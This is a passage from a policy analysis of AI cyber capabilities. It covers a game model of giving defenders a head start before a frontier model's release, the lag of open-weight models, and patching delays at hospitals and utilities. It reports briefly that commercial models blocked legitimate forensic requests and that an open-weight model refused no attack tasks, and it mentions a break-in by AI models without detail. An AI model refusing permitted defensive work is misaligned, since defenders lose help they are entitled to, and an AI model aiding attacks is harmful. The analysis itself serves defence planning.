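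| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender releases a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o, from 2024 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

With the head start in the last row, the defender finishes first again. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's losses. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps. The extra steps seem to be only part of the reason, because the defender also has more steps in the first row and still finishes first. They also estimate that exploit-writing improves 6.5-fold between the two models, while patch-testing improves only about threefold.

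For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the company's best choice is a head start of 24 weeks. That cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, so about four-fifths of the attacks still happen.

The figure of 168 days depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It applies to a game with two flaws, and with one flaw the best head start is 84 days. It also depends on how much each week of delay hurts the AI company. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this, so they chose a value for which the best answer is neither to release immediately nor to wait as long as possible. They accept that their model supports the strategy better than it supports any exact duration.

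The success rates are also estimates, made by five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, based on benchmark results and the models' documentation. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates to reflect the panel's disagreements, some head start was still best in 80–95% of cases. But five personas running on one model may share its mistakes. Their estimates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, whereas the PaperCut attacker went from an empty workspace to a real break-in in under four hours.

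The benefit of a head start in this game is also unsurprising, since it strengthens the defender and holds the attacker back, and the only drawback is the delay. For this to work in practice, the company has to keep the model away from attackers, and the defenders have to finish their repairs in time.

### How long a head start can last

One company can't decide alone how long the head start lasts, because a competitor may release a similar model. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded from both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same month. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, with safeguards, 63 days after Project Glasswing began.

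Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can also voluntarily give the US government certain frontier models for a risk review up to 30 days before release, according to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme. That allows time to test a model, but far too little for most of the repairs the testing might prompt. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the 30-day period and argues that a much longer review would undercut the economic and strategic benefits of releasing the model. Landolt and colleagues model the same trade-off, but note that a company weighing its own costs may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

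Open-weight models limit the head start more firmly, because users can remove the safeguards and no company can withdraw the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity. That is roughly 183 to 213 days, slightly longer than the 168 days in the game.

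AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The shorter figure came from tests of single skills and the longer one from tests on simulated networks. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

Attacks may also become much cheaper when open-weight models catch up. In AISI's comparison, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was much less capable. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the attack tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly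 less capable than the strongest closed American models, so the lag still gives defenders protection against the most advanced attacks.

### Is six months enough?

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and release a fix for a flaw after 10.2 weeks, as in the game. Open-weight models catch up around day 200.

| Owner | Days to install the fix | Day the owner is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Median organisation in Verizon's data | 43 | 114 |
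| Slowest owner in Landolt and colleagues' model | 63 | 134 |
| Hospital at the 471-day average | 471 | 542 |

The first two finish with at least two months to spare. The hospital finishes about 11 months after anyone can download a model as good as the one that found the flaw.

The hospital's problem starts much earlier, on day 71, when the fix comes out, because attackers can study a patch without the new model. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. An owner who is slow to install fixes therefore loses much of the protection from a head start when the software maker releases the fix, however long the AI company holds back its model.

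Software makers may not be ready by day 71 either. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by six to seven months, they would match it between early October and early November 2026. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Defenders may have longer, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

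Organisations that patch slowly could still use the head start to protect themselves in other ways. Six months is enough for many of them to list their old machines, take control pages off the internet and put a firewall in front of whatever they can't update. They don't need access to the new model to do this, but they do need someone to do the work and a warning that reaches the right person.

### Who is left out

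About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. Landolt and colleagues treat all defenders as a single player with full access to the new AI model, so they can't show what happens when only some defenders have it. They leave that for future work.

Restricted access also helps people outside the group who use its members' products. It doesn't cover products whose makers aren't included, such as an unusual medical device from a small manufacturer, or software that organisations wrote for themselves. Letting more organisations in would help, but would also create more chances for the model or its findings to leak.

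Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, according to Aspen Digital. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A ban on open-weight models would have removed that option, while attackers who had already downloaded a copy could have kept using it.

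Governments can also cut off access suddenly, as the US did with Mythos 5 in June. According to a commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI, many organisations will probably rely mainly on frontier companies' tools in the short term. Decisions like this could therefore interrupt their defences.

The National Academies think limits on access may buy time but are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable. Aspen Digital wants the US government to concentrate on helping defenders get and use AI. That emphasis makes sense because finding flaws is no longer the slow step. Limits on access can still complement this help, since a few months' delay is valuable to a software maker that can repair its products in that time, even if it does little for a hospital that can't fix its systems that quickly.

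### Proposals for organisations that patch slowly

CSIS wants Congress to fund security work on open-source software, at small and medium-sized businesses, and at local utilities. Without that funding, it expects all three to improve slowly because they lack money, urgency or expertise. Paying for repairs to shared open-source code has the widest reach, since one fix can go into thousands of products. Many open-source projects need paid maintainers more than they need further AI searches for vulnerabilities.

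In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate the handling of software flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes it but finds it unclear how Gold Eagle would help organisations that can't fix the flaws it tells them about. Aspen Digital also notes that most existing repair schemes for open-source software give maintainers no say in how the schemes are run.

For small utilities, Aspen Digital supports Project Kaleidoscope, a proposal by Ann Cleaveland of the University of California, Berkeley. It would link local sources of help, such as cybersecurity clinics, regional monitoring centres and state volunteer corps. Such help fits the evidence on patch lag better than handing out AI tools alone, because a water company with one IT employee needs somebody to find its old controllers and arrange a time to work on them. Aspen Digital warns that giving out models without people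 to check the results "delivers noise without signal".

CSIS expects upgrades to old industrial control systems to be expensive and to need some custom-built solutions, but it does not estimate the cost. This makes it hard to compare replacing a device with isolating it, though isolation is probably the better use of a small budget in the short term.

Subsidies could also weaken organisations' incentive to spend their own money on security. If a government pays to replace unsupported equipment, organisations that were about to replace theirs may wait for a grant, and those that already paid may feel cheated. The risk is greater if Murphy and Stone are right that many organisations deliberately neglected security to save money. Governments could limit it by funding only organisations that can't afford the work and requiring them to budget for supporting the new equipment. But a strict test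 of need would delay the work while attacks are already happening.

Vendor liability would shift more of the cost to manufacturers. A law could, for example, make a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a serious flaw that it knew about and failed to fix within a promised support period. The manufacturer is often the only party able to write the fix, so it is the right one to give an incentive. Liability would probably raise prices, and some manufacturers might promise shorter support in response. Lawmakers would also have to protect volunteers who give their code away from liability. A law for new products would not cover older ones, such as the refrigeration controllers that Danfoss stopped updating in 2016.

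CSIS proposes a milder form of pressure through government purchasing. Federal agencies and industry would agree on minimum security requirements, which six months later would apply to software that the government or its contractors buy. Other customers would benefit when vendors improved a product they also sell to the government. The pressure would be weaker on companies with few government customers, which may include many makers of specialised equipment.

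Moving to the cloud avoids some of these problems, and CSIS thinks it may already be making small businesses safer, because they get the same protection as a large company using the same servers. But it also makes them more dependent on a few suppliers, and the devices they use to connect can still be vulnerable. Aspen Digital points out that organisations that rely on a frontier model for defence also need a plan for losing access to it. A large company can keep an open-weight model on its own hardware as a backup, but a small water utility will probably need a shared service to run one for it.
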